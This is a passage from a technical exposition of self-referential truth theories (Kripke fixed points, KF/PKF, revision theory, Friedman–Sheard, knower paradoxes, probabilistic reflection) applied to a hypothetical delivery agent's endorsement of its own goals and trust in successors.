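The process can also start with g3 already on the endorsed list. Its standard then comes out true, so the operation keeps it there. If g3 starts on the rejected list, its standard comes out false and it stays rejected. The four goals therefore have three fixed points:

| Fixed point | g1 | g2 | g3 | g4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the least | endorsed | endorsed | undecided | undecided |
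| a larger one | endorsed | endorsed | endorsed | undecided |
| another larger one | endorsed | endorsed | rejected | undecided |

The agent neither endorses nor rejects g4 in any fixed point, because endorsing it makes its standard false and rejecting it makes its standard true. Kripke calls a sentence *paradoxical* if it has no truth value in any fixed point. By this test, g4 is paradoxical and g3 is merely ungrounded. The dependency graph in the section on hierarchies could not show this difference. Every goal in that section's endless list is also paradoxical, since the agent endorses each one if and only if it endorses none of the later ones.

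For some undecided goals, a verdict would be less arbitrary than it would be for g3. Suppose goal g5 has the standard "the agent endorses g5 or rejects g5". It is undecided in the least fixed point, because its standard depends on the verdict on g5 itself. But the agent cannot reject g5 in any fixed point, since a rejection would satisfy the standard. Kripke calls a fixed point *intrinsic* if none of its verdicts conflicts with a verdict in any other fixed point, and there is always a largest intrinsic one. If we add g5 to the agent's list, the agent endorses g1, g2 and g5 in the largest intrinsic fixed point.

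Accepting every goal that is not rejected in any fixed point would be a mistake. Let g6 have the standard "the agent endorses g3 or rejects g3". g6 is endorsed in every fixed point where it has a verdict, but only because g3 has an arbitrary verdict there, so g6 has no verdict in any intrinsic fixed point. Kripke does not firmly recommend the least fixed point or any other as an account of truth, and the choice raises further questions for goals.

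### What one predicate can do

An agent with this predicate keeps everything that the finite levels of Tarski's hierarchy provide, because it can define each level's truth predicate in the fixed-point language. "True₁" applies to true sentences that don't contain the word "true", "true₂" applies to true sentences built from the basic vocabulary and "true₁", and so on. None of these predicates has gaps.

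The agent can also say "some of my beliefs are false" without a level number, and the sentence is true if at least one belief is false. The corresponding sentence about goals is "there is a goal of mine that I do not endorse". If the agent also had a goal of delivering to an address that its standards reject, this sentence would be true. With only g1 to g4, it is undecided, because the agent rejects nothing and has no verdict on g3 or g4. A single paradoxical goal therefore prevents the agent from concluding that it endorses all its goals, but the agent can still identify goals that it rejects.

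Knowledge can be a predicate in this setting too. Kripke suggested defining "x is known" as "the agent knows that x is true", which combines a modal operator with the truth predicate. He thought the approach might also work without operators, but had no idea how.

Perlis rebuilt the theory for artificial reasoners in 1985, using ordinary classical logic. In place of the T-schema it has

True("φ") ↔ φ*

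where φ* is φ with every "'ψ' is not true" changed to "'not ψ' is true". If φ never denies that anything is true, φ* is just φ. The denial "'1 = 2' is not true" counts as true if and only if "not 1 = 2" does, which gives the expected answer. The axioms are consistent with any consistent starting theory, and Perlis's proof follows Kripke's stages. It begins with a predicate that is true of nothing and adds φ once φ* holds. φ* contains no denials of truth, so it continues to hold as the predicate grows.

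In Perlis's example, Bill tells Sue, who could be a robot, that whatever John said about him is a lie. She replies that John said she could trust what Bill says. If Sue used the T-schema, she would derive a contradiction, and from that every other sentence. Under Perlis's axioms, she concludes that neither Bill's remark nor John's is true and keeps reasoning.

The agent concludes that neither the liar sentence λ nor its negation is true. But λ is the claim that λ is not true, so the agent also asserts λ. Perlis accepts this odd result on the grounds that "true" now means "true and grounded".

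Perlis's 1988 paper adds belief and knowledge in two alternative theories. In STAT, the agent believes what its theory proves, and its true beliefs count as knowledge. By Löb's theorem, the agent can then affirm "if I believe φ, then φ" only when it already proves φ. Perlis finds this too strict, since an agent may have good grounds for thinking that if it believes it has an elder brother, then it has one. The other theory, DYNA, can include every such statement, as long as φ does not mention belief.

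The consistency proof for DYNA interprets "I believe φ" as "φ is true in some chosen model of the agent's original theory". A delivery agent could therefore trust all its beliefs about parcels and vans. But it could not always infer "I believe φ" after proving φ, because the theory guarantees this step only when φ is a theorem of the original theory. This restriction on φ amounts to a two-level hierarchy. Perlis left open how many statements of trust or distrust an agent could keep if it had to prove "I believe φ" exactly when it proves φ.

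### Knowledge that later stages can withdraw

The construction depends on monotonicity, which some useful concepts lack. Many philosophers hold that knowledge requires *safe* belief, meaning that φ is true in all the most similar situations in which the agent believes it. Suppose the agent correctly believes φ. In one similar situation φ is not true, but the agent doesn't believe it there, because that belief depends on a claim about truth that is still undecided. The agent's actual belief in φ therefore counts as safe. At the next stage that claim is decided, the agent in the similar situation comes to believe φ, and the operation withdraws its verdict that the actual belief is safe.

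In *Truth and Subjunctive Theories of Knowledge*, Stern (2021) proves that fixed points still exist. The proof tracks how deeply a sentence nests the truth predicate. A sentence's truth value may change while the process works through the nesting, but is stable after that. Sentences like the liar never get a truth value. However, there may be no least fixed point, in which case Kripke's definition of "grounded" no longer applies.

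The result requires "safely believes" to be a basic expression of the language. Ernest Sosa's original version was a conditional: if the agent were to believe φ, φ would be so. A language with a general conditional of this kind contains a sentence δ, "If δ were true, 0 would equal 1." Suppose a fixed point makes δ true in some situation. The conditional covers that situation, so 0 = 1 would have to hold there, which is impossible. So δ is true in no situation. But a conditional is automatically true if its "if" clause is true in no situation, so the fixed point must make δ true, which is a contradiction. Under the usual semantics for such conditionals, there are therefore no fixed points. This is awkward for the theory as a model of agents, because an agent that plans has to consider what would happen if it acted differently.

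### What the agent cannot report

We can see that g4 is undecided, but the agent cannot say so, because "I do not endorse g4" and "I neither endorse nor reject g4" are both undecided too. A predicate "undecided" that was always either true or false of a goal would break monotonicity, since g2 is undecided at stage 1 and endorsed at stage 2. It would also create a new paradox with a goal that the agent endorses if and only if it rejects that goal or leaves it undecided.

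Kripke concedes that "the ghost of the Tarski hierarchy is still with us," because we need a richer language, in which we can discuss the whole process of constructing the fixed point, to say that a liar sentence is not true.

One reply is to *close off* the predicate when the process ends, counting it as false of everything outside the true list. The agent can then say "I do not endorse g4", and classical logic applies again. But g4 now meets its standard and the agent still does not endorse it, so the agent's rule for endorsing goals fails in that one case. Perlis's agent is in the same position when it asserts λ and denies that λ is true. Kripke adds that the closed-off predicate expresses truth for the language as it was before closing off. Truth for the new language needs another predicate.

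The hierarchy that returns is much less of a burden than Tarski's, since the agent can make everyday judgements with one predicate and needs another only to discuss how the first works. Kripke argues that ordinary speakers get by without notions like "grounded" and "paradoxical", which arise when philosophers reflect on truth. That defence is weaker for an agent built to audit itself. A program outside the agent's language could flag g4 for its designers, but the agent couldn't reason about the flag because its language would have no sentence for it.

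### How much the agent can prove

In strong Kleene logic, even "if φ then φ" is undecided when φ is. No sentence is true purely because of its logical form, so the agent has to work with rules of inference instead of logical truths. Solomon Feferman complained that "nothing like sustained ordinary reasoning can be carried on" in such logics. His own theory, KF (Kripke–Feferman), therefore uses classical logic to describe the fixed points from outside. Volker Halbach and Leon Horsten later proposed PKF ("partial" KF), a theory for reasoning inside the fixed points while keeping the gaps.

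| | KF | PKF |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | classical | allows gaps |
| Can the agent always pass between φ and "φ is true"? | no | yes |
| Transfinite induction for sentences containing "true" | up to any ordinal below ε₀ | up to any ordinal below ω^ω |

*Transfinite induction* extends ordinary induction from the whole numbers to the ordinals, and how far along the ordinals a theory can prove it is a standard measure of the theory's strength. The ordinal ε₀ is the limit of the sequence ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on, so PKF stops at the second term while KF covers them all. Feferman showed that KF proves the same statements of arithmetic as a Tarskian hierarchy with levels up to ε₀. The matching hierarchy for PKF has levels only up to ω^ω. An agent that reasons with gaps therefore cannot prove some truths of arithmetic that its classical counterpart can.

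The gaps seem less to blame than this suggests. Castaldo and Stern (2020), in *KF, PKF, and Reinhardt's Program*, review results by Halbach and Carlo Nicolai that trace the difference to induction. If both theories may use induction only for sentences without "true", PKF proves exactly the sentences that KF proves to be true. The same holds if KF keeps its full induction and PKF gets the missing transfinite induction as an extra assumption. So the designer can make up the loss, but only by adding as an assumption something that a classical reasoner can prove.

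An agent could also use KF only as a tool for calculation, an idea that goes back to William Reinhardt in the 1980s. It would reason classically but adopt φ only when KF proves "φ is true". A critic may object that the proof could pass through steps that are not true. For example, KF has the axiom that a sentence is true if and only if its double negation is. This axiom is not true in any fixed point with gaps, because its instance for the liar is undecided.

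Castaldo and Stern reply that we should look at inferences instead of sentences. The step from φ to "not not φ" preserves truth even though the axiom isn't true. They prove that whenever KF proves a sentence true, the sentence has a derivation in which KF proves that every step preserves truth. That seems a good enough reason to rely on the results.

Kripke's construction also works with rules other than Kleene's, provided they are monotone. Under Bas van Fraassen's *supervaluations*, a sentence is true if every way of filling the gaps makes it true. The agent can then assert "φ or not φ" for every φ, and can truly say in one sentence that every theorem of classical logic is true. But it must also accept that "A or B" can be true when neither A nor B is.

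### Waiting for a verdict

No program can list the contents of the least fixed point if the language contains arithmetic. No program can list even stage 1, because it includes every truth of arithmetic, and later stages are more complex still. Kripke reports that the process runs through every ordinal that a program can describe and ends at the first one that no program can describe. John Burgess worked out the complexity of Kripke's theory and several rivals in 1986.

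For a short list of goals this hardly matters. Each stage before the last settles at least one goal, so four goals need at most four stages if the agent can look up the relevant facts. An agent with more general goals can reason from the axioms of KF or PKF, which a program *can* list, but it will miss some verdicts.

But such an agent can't always tell whether a verdict is slow or will never come. If a goal is undecided after a million steps, it may be like g3, or its standard may depend on a fact about numbers that the agent hasn't yet proved. The designer therefore has to decide how the agent should behave in the meantime, which the theory doesn't specify.

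### Trusting everything one proves

With a single truth predicate, the agent can replace the soundness schema with one sentence:

∀x (Provable(x) → True(x))

The sentence "Everything I can prove is true" covers theorems that contain the word "true" as well as theorems about parcels. But KF can't prove this sentence if KF is consistent. KF proves that "0 = 1" is not true, so if it also proved that all its theorems are true, it would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

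Could the designers add the sentence to KF as a new axiom? Fischer, Nicolai and Horsten (2017), in *Iterated Reflection over Full Disquotational Truth*, show that this has an unwelcome consequence for the liar sentence λ:

1. KF proves "either λ holds and is not true, or λ does not hold and is true".
2. By the new axiom, that statement is true.
3. In KF, a true "or" statement has a true side.
4. If the left side is true, then λ is true and so is "λ is not true". KF treats the truth of "λ is not true" as the truth of "not λ".
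5. If the right side is true, then "not λ" is true and so is "λ is true". KF treats the truth of "λ is true" as the truth of λ.
6. Either way, both λ and "not λ" are true.

The new axiom thus rules out every fixed point in which no sentence is both true and false. Fischer and colleagues explain that KF is unsound by its own notion of truth. It proves "λ or not λ", for example, which is not true in any of those fixed points.

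The result is an outright contradiction in some versions of KF but not others. *The Modal Logics of Kripke-Feferman Truth* (2020) describes stronger versions that add an axiom making truth consistent or one making it complete. Under the consistency axiom, no sentence is both true and false, which contradicts line 6. *Truth and Feasible Reducibility* (2019) notes that this axiom is incompatible even with the rule that lets an agent infer "φ is true" from a proof of φ. With the axiom, KF proves that λ is not true and so proves λ. The rule would then let the agent infer that λ is true, which is a contradiction.

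Without the consistency axiom, KF can consistently adopt the statement that all KF's theorems are true. One model that shows this counts a sentence as true unless the least fixed point makes it false. An undecided sentence and its negation then both count as true, but KF's axioms still hold. Every theorem of KF also counts as true, because each theorem holds when we close off the least fixed point, and a sentence that holds there cannot be false in the fixed point. But if the agent treated endorsement the same way, it would both endorse and reject g4, which is a poor basis for action.

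The agent can still add the uniform soundness schema to KF without this trouble. It can then rely on each theorem, but it can't call all of them true. Fischer and colleagues prove that these two forms of trust coincide for a wide class of theories in logics that allow gaps. They state both forms as rules that apply once the agent has shown that something is provable.

Fischer and colleagues start from a weak theory in which φ and "φ is true" follow from each other. They extend it in rounds, each adding trust in the previous theory's theorems and rules of inference. After two rounds, the theory has all the principles of PKF and proves more transfinite induction than PKF does. Further rounds reach the strength of KF. Because each round adds trust only in the theory before it, an agent that wants to approve a successor as strong as itself still faces the Löbian obstacle.

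## Revision: one truth predicate applied in stages

Kripke's agent never withdraws a verdict, but it has no verdict on some of its goals. In the revision theory, the agent always has a yes or no answer for everything, including the liar sentence, but it treats these answers as guesses and keeps re-evaluating them. Hans Herzberger and Anil Gupta developed the theory independently and published it in 1982, and Gupta and Nuel Belnap wrote the standard account in 1993.

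### Guess, evaluate, guess again

A *hypothesis* assigns 1 (true) or 0 (not true) to every sentence. The *revision rule* takes a hypothesis h and returns a new one, h′:

h′(φ) = 1 if φ holds when "true" applies to exactly the sentences that h marks 1; otherwise h′(φ) = 0

Evaluation uses classical logic, so "φ or not φ" holds under every hypothesis. If h marks the liar sentence λ with 0, then λ holds under h, so h′ marks it 1. The next revision marks it 0 again. The agent goes through the usual paradoxical reasoning, but it never concludes that λ is both true and not true, because the two conclusions belong to different stages.

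For goals, 1 means "endorsed" and the rule evaluates each goal's standard. The delivery agent always gives g1 the value 1, because the order book lists it. It gives g2 the value that g1 had at the previous stage, g3 the value that g3 had, and g4 the opposite of the value that g4 had. Written in the order (g1, g2, g3, g4), two sequences of stages look like this:

| Stage | Starting from "reject all" | Starting from "endorse all" |
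|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0,0,0,0) | (1,1,1,1) |
| 1 | (1,0,0,1) | (1,1,1,0) |
| 2 | (1,1,0,0) | (1,1,1,1) |
| 3 | (1,1,0,1) | (1,1,1,0) |

In the first sequence, the agent mistakenly rejects g2 at stage 1 because it had not yet endorsed g1 at stage 0. It corrects this at stage 2. Kripke's agent avoids such mistakes by leaving g2 undecided until it has settled g1.

A verdict is *stable* in a sequence if it stays the same from some stage onwards, and *categorical* if it is stable with the same value in every sequence. From all sixteen possible starting points, the agent endorses g1 and g2 after two revisions and continues to endorse them. The verdict on the self-certifying g3 is stable in each sequence but keeps whatever value it started with. The verdict on the self-defeating g4 alternates forever.

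With a finite list of goals, the agent can find the categorical verdicts by looking for repetition. *Truth, Meaning, Experience* (Antonelli 2012), a review of Gupta's essays, describes the use of *reflexive* hypotheses, the ones that revision eventually returns to. Any verdict that is the same in all of them no longer depends on the first guess. For the four goals, the reflexive hypotheses are the four that begin (1,1), so the agent can assert without qualification that it endorses g1 and g2.

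### Where the two single-level theories disagree

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Revision Theory of Truth* gives an example in which revision seems to do better than Kripke's stages:

- A: B is true or C is true.
- B: A is true.
- C: A is not true.

Whether or not A is true, one of B and C is true, so A is true. Therefore B is true and C is not. Revision gives these results within three steps, whatever truth values it starts from. Kripke's least fixed point leaves all three sentences undecided, because the truth value of each depends on that of another.

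The same thing happens with two goals from the section on fixed points. The agent's standard for g5 was "the agent endorses g5 or rejects g5", and its standard for g6 was "the agent endorses g3 or rejects g3". Under every hypothesis, the agent either endorses or rejects each goal, so it endorses both g5 and g6 after one revision. Kripke's intrinsic fixed points include a verdict on g5 but none on g6. The revision agent knows that it has a verdict on g3, even though it accepts that this verdict is arbitrary.

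Revision does worse on the two reviewers who each gave two right and two wrong parcel verdicts and then added, "Most of the other reviewer's verdicts are wrong." The hypothesis that one remark is right and the other wrong is stable. But if the first hypothesis is that both remarks are right, the next is that both are wrong, and the hypotheses keep alternating. The rule revises both remarks at once, so from there it never reaches either consistent answer. Revising one remark at a time would reach one immediately, but which one would depend on the order.

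The agent can also state "there is a goal of mine that I do not endorse" at any stage. With only g1 to g4, this sentence is always true if the agent started by rejecting g3. If it started by endorsing g3, the sentence's truth value alternates along with the verdict on g4. Kripke's agent has no verdict on this sentence, so the gain is modest.

### Beyond the finite stages

Like Kripke's process, revision has to continue past the finite stages to handle the series "snow is white", "'Snow is white' is true", and so on. If the first hypothesis marks everything 0, each revision marks only one more member as true, so "Everything in this series is true" is false at every finite stage. Stages such as ω, which have no immediate predecessor, are called *limit stages*.

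At a limit stage there is no immediately preceding hypothesis to revise. A verdict that has become stable by then keeps its value, so at ω every member of the series is true, and the general sentence is true from stage ω+1 onwards. It is harder to choose a value for a verdict that is still changing.

| Limit rule | An unsettled verdict becomes | g4 at stage ω |
|---|---|---|
| Herzberger (1982) | 0 | rejected |
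| Gupta (1982) | whatever it was at stage 0 | as it started |
| Gupta and Belnap (1993) | either 0 or 1, and every resulting sequence counts | rejected in some sequences, endorsed in others |

The choice of rule can affect verdicts that seem unrelated to it. Suppose the agent has a second self-defeating goal, a copy of g4 that depends only on itself. Goal g7 has the standard "the agent endorses both g4 and its copy, or neither". Herzberger's rule sets both self-defeating goals to 0 at ω, so they alternate in step from then on, and the agent endorses g7 whatever the starting values were. Under Gupta's original rule, the agent ends up endorsing g7 only if the two goals started with the same value. Under the 1993 rule, g7 gets no categorical verdict.

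Aladdin Yaqūb objected that the 1993 rule still allows sequences in which two independent liar sentences agree forever, and called this an artefact of the method. His remedy makes the verdicts at one limit stage depend on those at others. In 2019, Catrin Campbell-Moore proposed instead that if all the hypotheses from some stage onwards share a property of a suitable kind, the limit hypothesis must have that property too. With the right choice of properties, the hypothesis at every limit stage is a complete and consistent set of sentences.

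An agent that judges only a finite list of goals can ignore this dispute, because its hypotheses must start repeating after finitely many revisions. *Some remarks on the finite theory of revision* (Bruni 2015) examines the less-studied version of the theory, which stops at finite stages. A practical advantage of this version is that some forms of it have complete proof systems, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whereas Philip Kremer proved in 1993 that Gupta and Belnap's two main systems for circular definitions have none. The limit rule matters for an agent that generalises over infinitely many of its own judgements, as it does when it claims that everything it can prove is true.

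Some verdicts keep changing, but only briefly after each limit stage. One example is an endless list of goals k0, k1, k2 and so on. The agent endorses k0 if and only if there is some goal on the list that it does not endorse. It endorses each later goal if and only if it endorses the one before it.

| Stage | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | ... | ω | ω+1 | ω+2 | ω+3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ... | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
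| k1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | ... | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| k2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | ... | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

At ω the agent endorses the whole list, so at ω+1 it has to reject k0. The rejection then moves down the list, one goal per stage, until the next limit stage, when the agent endorses everything again and the cycle restarts. The verdict on k0 is *nearly stable*, which means after some point it changes only within finitely many stages of a limit.

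Gupta and Belnap offered one theory of truth based on stability and another based on near stability, and did not choose between them. Near stability preserves the law that "not φ" is true if and only if φ is not true. Stability loses this law because the 1993 limit rule can mark both λ and "not λ" as true at ω, and the law then fails until the next revision restores it. But Kremer argued in 2010 that under near stability, truth can behave non-classically even in a language with no vicious circles, which is the same criticism Gupta and Belnap had made of Kripke's least fixed point.

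### Circular definitions

Gupta and Belnap treat truth as one example of a concept with a circular definition. Such a definition has the form

G(x) =df A(x, G)

where the condition A may itself use G. A hypothesis is a guess about which things are G, and the revision rule applies A to that guess. For truth, the definition consists of all the instances of the T-schema. The symbol "=df" connects each stage with the next, unlike the ordinary "if and only if", which would connect two claims at the same stage. The liar's instance, "λ is true =df λ is not true", therefore doesn't lead to a contradiction.

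This method suits endorsement even better than truth, because the designer's standards are themselves the circular definition of "endorsed", and nobody has to argue about whether they capture the meaning of an existing word. Kremer proved that revision can also define every concept that has an inductive, or step-by-step, definition. Circular definitions can remove things from a concept as well as add them, which inductive definitions cannot do.

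Gupta and Standefer, in *Conditionals in Theories of Truth*, argue that the step from φ to "φ is true" and the step back need two different conditionals, each with its own logic, and they add both to the revision theory. In his book *The Concept of Truth* (2026), which includes a supplement on the revision theory, Gupta defends a particular logic of truth by looking at what the concept does in everyday thinking. He uses this logic against *deflationism*, the view that the concept of truth has only a logical role, such as letting people endorse statements they cannot list. He argues that truth also has a substantive role in metaphysics, and that asking what reality is like is, in effect, asking what truth is. An agent's designer can stay neutral on this because the agent needs its truth predicate mainly for the logical role that deflationists accept.

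### Rational choice as a circular concept

Several essays in Gupta's collection *Circularity, Definition and Truth* argue that circular definitions also give better theories of rationality and knowledge. Rationality is a natural candidate because what is rational for one player in a game often depends on what is rational for the other, and vice versa. One can define a player's rational choice as the best reply to the other player's rational choice, then start with a guess about which choices are rational and revise it by applying the definition repeatedly.

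Suppose the delivery agent chooses a north or south route while a loading robot chooses to load early or late. The first number in each cell is the agent's payoff and the second is the loader's.

| | Load early | Load late |
|---|---|---|
| Go north | 3, 2 | 2, 1 |
| Go south | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |

Start with the hypothesis that the rational choices are south and late.

1. The agent's best reply to late loading is north, because 2 is more than 0. The loader's best reply to south is late, because 2 is more than 1. The new hypothesis is north and late.
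2. North is still the agent's best reply. The loader's best reply to north is early, because 2 is more than 1. The new hypothesis is north and early.
3. Each of these choices is the best reply to the other, so the hypothesis no longer changes.

Every other start leads to the same pair within two revisions. The agent's choice behaves like g1, since north is best whatever the loader does, and the loader's choice behaves like g2. A pair of choices that revision leaves unchanged is a *Nash equilibrium*, the standard solution concept in game theory.

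Other games behave like the harder goals. If two agents only want to arrive at the same door, any hypothesis in which they choose the same door is stable. A hypothesis in which they choose different doors makes them swap forever, like the reviewers who call each other wrong. If one agent wants to meet the other and the other wants to avoid it, the hypotheses repeat in a cycle of four. Game theorists usually have the players randomise in that case, but a rule that names a single choice for each player does not allow this.

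Gupta's own definition covers games in which each player always has a single best reply. André Chapuis applied circular definitions to rational decisions in 2003, and in 2018 Riccardo Bruni and Giacomo Sillari extended Gupta's approach to games in which a player can have several equally good best replies. The approach gives the right answer in the route game and explains why the players should expect each other to reach it. But in games where the hypotheses don't settle, which are the ones where players most need advice, it adds little to ordinary game theory.

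### Acting before the verdicts settle

The agent's verdict on g4 alternates forever, but the agent has to act at some particular time. It may pursue the goal if it consults the verdict after an even number of revisions, and abandon the goal if it does so after an odd number. The number of revisions could depend on something as irrelevant as processor speed.

The obvious solution is to let the agent act only on categorical verdicts. For a finite list of goals, it can find these by running the process from each starting hypothesis until a hypothesis recurs. It will then pursue g1 and g2 but not g3 or g4. This policy is sensible, but the designer has to add it, and for these four goals it gives the same results as acting on Kripke's least fixed point. It may also be slow, because n goals give 2ⁿ starting hypotheses, which is about a billion for thirty goals.

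The agent also can't describe the policy in its own language without restriction. Suppose its language had a predicate "categorically endorsed" that was always correct, and the agent had a goal g8 that it endorses if and only if it does not categorically endorse g8. If the agent categorically endorsed g8, the standard for g8 would fail at every stage, so the agent would reject g8. If it did not, the standard would hold at every stage, so the agent would categorically endorse g8. Both cases are contradictory, so a correct account of which verdicts are categorical needs a richer language, as Kripke's account of which sentences are undecided did.

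Revising g3 raises a different problem. Yaqūb concludes that the facts outside the language do not determine which sentences are true, because the revision process needs a starting hypothesis. Gupta and Belnap disagree. They hold that the facts do fix the meaning of "true", because its meaning is the revision rule itself, and the rule simply gives no categorical verdict on the truth-teller. The difference matters in practice for an agent. If the agent acts on whatever its current revision sequence has settled, its designers' first guess about g3 becomes permanent, and the agent cannot discover by reflection that it was only a guess.

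### Belief and knowledge in stages

Nicholas Asher and Hans Kamp applied revision to belief and knowledge in *The Knower's Paradox and Representational Theories of Attitudes* (1986). They combined it with *possible worlds*, the usual way of modelling what an agent knows. An agent knows φ if φ is true in every world the agent cannot rule out. If φ mentions knowledge, evaluating it requires a hypothesis about what the agent knows, and that hypothesis can be revised in stages.

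Suppose a robot cannot tell whether the striped block is on the white one or on the floor, so it considers two worlds, one for each case. The first revision gets the block's position right in each world. Since the worlds disagree, the robot does not know where the block is. The next revision makes "I do not know that the striped block is on the white one" true in both worlds, so the robot now knows that it does not know. Each further layer of introspection takes one more revision. A sentence equivalent to "I do not know this sentence", which produced the knower paradoxes, alternates between true and false from one revision to the next, as the liar sentence does.

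Gorbow (2023), in *A genuinely untyped solution to the knower paradoxes*, uses a similar method to interpret two formal theories. The weaker one, DCB ("deductively closed belief"), extends arithmetic with a few principles. There is at least one agent, and an agent that believes φ and φ → ψ also believes ψ. The remaining principle is the *reflection axiom*:

For every agent a and every sentence φ, if DCB proves φ, then a believes φ.

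The diagonal lemma allows this axiom to refer to DCB even though the axiom is part of DCB. Despite its name, the axiom does not express the agent's trust in DCB. It goes from proof to *belief*, whereas the soundness schema goes from proof to fact. An agent that believed every sentence would satisfy the axiom.

In the stronger theory, KT ("knowledge and truth"), "believes" means "knows". KT adds the Friedman–Sheard theory of truth (FS) and the principle that whatever an agent knows is true. It also has the rule that if KT proves φ, it proves that every agent knows φ. The reflection axiom still covers only theorems of DCB. If it covered KT, every theorem of KT would be known and therefore true, and KT would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

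KT proves that every theorem of DCB is true, because agents know those theorems. So a theory with a single knowledge predicate and a single truth predicate still proves only that a weaker part of itself is true. This repeats one step of the hierarchy of theories, even though the language has no levels.

The obvious introspection principle, "if I know φ, then I know that I know φ", contradicts KT, so Gorbow replaces it with "if I know that φ is true, then I know that I know φ". The difference matters when an agent doesn't know what a name refers to. Suppose line 12 of a log is "0 = 0" and the agent hasn't read the log. The agent knows the sentence on line 12, since it knows that 0 = 0, but it doesn't know that the sentence on line 12 is true or that it knows this sentence.

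In DCB, *common belief* has a self-referential definition. It is common belief in a group that φ if and only if everyone in the group believes φ and believes that φ is common belief. One might worry that several different predicates fit this description. Gorbow uses Löb's theorem to show that DCB proves any two of them equivalent:

1. Let X be the statement that two such predicates apply to the same sentences.
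2. If DCB proves X, then by the reflection axiom every agent believes X.
3. Everyone who believes that φ falls under one predicate then believes that it falls under the other.
4. Each predicate depends only on what the group believes, so the two predicates do apply to the same sentences. That is X.
5. DCB can prove all this, so it proves "if DCB proves X, then X". By Löb's theorem, it proves X.

The argument does not carry over to KT, where a predicate that applies to nothing also satisfies the definition because no one can know a contradiction. Gorbow therefore recommends defining common knowledge in DCB and reasoning about it in KT. This constructive use of self-reference would be awkward with Tarski's levels, and it could help agents that need to coordinate.

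### What the Friedman–Sheard theory proves

FS, which Harvey Friedman and Michael Sheard introduced in 1987, uses classical logic and one truth predicate. Its axioms make truth follow the ordinary meanings of "not", "and" and "every" for all sentences, including those that contain "true". For example, "not φ" is true if and only if φ is not true. FS has two rules in place of the T-schema. If it proves φ, it proves that φ is true, and if it proves that φ is true, it proves φ.

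Volker Halbach showed in 1994 that for any finite part of FS, there is a number of revisions after which that part holds at every finite stage, whatever the starting hypothesis. A proof uses only finitely many axioms and rules, so FS is consistent.

But FS is *ω-inconsistent*. This means that for some property, it proves that 0 has the property, that 1 has it, that 2 has it, and so on for every number, and yet it also proves that some number lacks it. Gorbow notes that this follows from a theorem that Vann McGee proved in 1985. The proof uses a version of the endless list of goals above, with sentences in place of goals:

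- s0: Some sentence on this list is not true.
- s1: s0 is true.
- s2: s1 is true.
- And so on.

FS reasons about the list as follows.

1. Suppose s0 fails. Then every sentence on the list is true, including s0.
2. In particular, s1, s2 and all the later sentences are true. So "s0 is true", "s1 is true" and so on are all true.
3. By the axiom for "every", "Every sentence on this list is true" is also true.
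4. This is the negation of s0. By the axiom for "not", s0 is not true, which contradicts line 1.
5. So s0 holds, and some sentence on the list is not true.
6. Having proved s0, FS proves that s0 is true, which is s1. It then proves that s1 is true, which is s2, and so on without end.

For each number n, FS therefore proves that sₙ is true, but it also proves that one of these sentences is not true. This is not an outright contradiction, because no finite proof can combine all the instances. The revision stages show how this can happen. At every finite stage after the first, the list contains an untrue sentence, and each revision moves it further down. It disappears only at ω, and FS describes only what holds at finite stages.

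This limits self-trust. Suppose the designers add the uniform soundness schema for FS, "for every number n, if FS proves φ(n), then φ(n)". Arithmetic can prove that the recipe in line 6 works for every n, so FS proves "for every n, FS proves that sₙ is true". The schema then implies that every sentence on the list is true, which contradicts line 5. The designers therefore cannot consistently add to FS the general principle that its theorems hold, even as a new axiom that refers only to the old theory. They can add the corresponding principle to KF, the classical theory of Kripke's fixed points.

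The ordinary soundness schema, which has a separate statement "if FS proves φ, then φ" for each sentence φ, is safe to add to FS. If FS proves φ, then φ holds at every sufficiently late finite stage, and if FS does not prove φ, the statement is trivially true. Each statement therefore holds from some finite stage onwards, so no contradiction can follow from any number of them.

For successors, this means that an agent can vouch for each member of an endless line but not for the line as a whole. For example, the first agent might report "Some report in our line is not true", and each successor might report only that its predecessor's report is true. An agent that reasons in FS can prove that any particular report someone names is true. It also believes that one of the reports is untrue, but it can never find out which. As in the procrastination paradox, each step looks fine and the problem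 appears only in the endless series.

The problem arises even when the line of successors is finite. If the designers put FS instead of PA at the bottom of the hierarchy of theories, the next theory up is inconsistent, so no agent can use the hierarchy to approve a successor that reasons in FS. KT includes FS and has the same problem.

Gorbow defends FS by arguing that each proof uses only finitely many axioms, and that these hold for the ordinary numbers after enough revisions. This is a good reason to rely on any single theorem, but not on all of them at once, which is what an agent does when it installs a successor and leaves it to act.

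A designer can limit the damage by restricting general trust to sentences that don't contain "true". Revision never changes the truth value of such a sentence, so whatever FS proves about numbers is correct. The uniform schema for these sentences is also consistent with FS. An agent could then trust a successor's proofs that the parcel will stay undamaged at every future time. It could not extend the same trust to proofs about a goal such as "every report that my successors send is true", which designers might well want to give to a line of agents that audit one another.

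## Degrees of belief about one's own beliefs

Tarski proved that a classical language cannot contain its own truth predicate, but his theorem leaves open whether it can contain its own *probability function*, an expression P(φ) for how likely the agent thinks φ is. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proved that it very nearly can, a result they found at a workshop hosted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In the excerpt from their paper in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper*, they object to Kripke's gaps because a language with gaps cannot test whether a sentence is undecided, and many sentences that matter to an introspective agent, not only liar sentences, may turn out to be undecided.

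### Almost knowing one's own probabilities

An agent's probabilities are *coherent* if theorems of its base theory get 1, contradictions get 0, and P(φ) is always the sum of P(φ and ψ) and P(φ and not ψ). Coherence alone does not stop an agent from being wrong about itself. It could give φ probability 1 and be certain that it gives φ probability 0. The 2013 paper therefore adds the *probabilistic reflection principle*, for all fractions a and b and every sentence φ, including sentences that mention P:

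if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1

Under the principle, an agent that gives "the parcel is in the van" probability 0.7 is certain that the probability it assigns lies between 0.69 and 0.71, and also between 0.6999 and 0.7001. The principle does not require the agent to be certain that the value is exactly 0.7.

The diagonal lemma supplies a probabilistic liar G, equivalent to "my probability for G is below 0.5".

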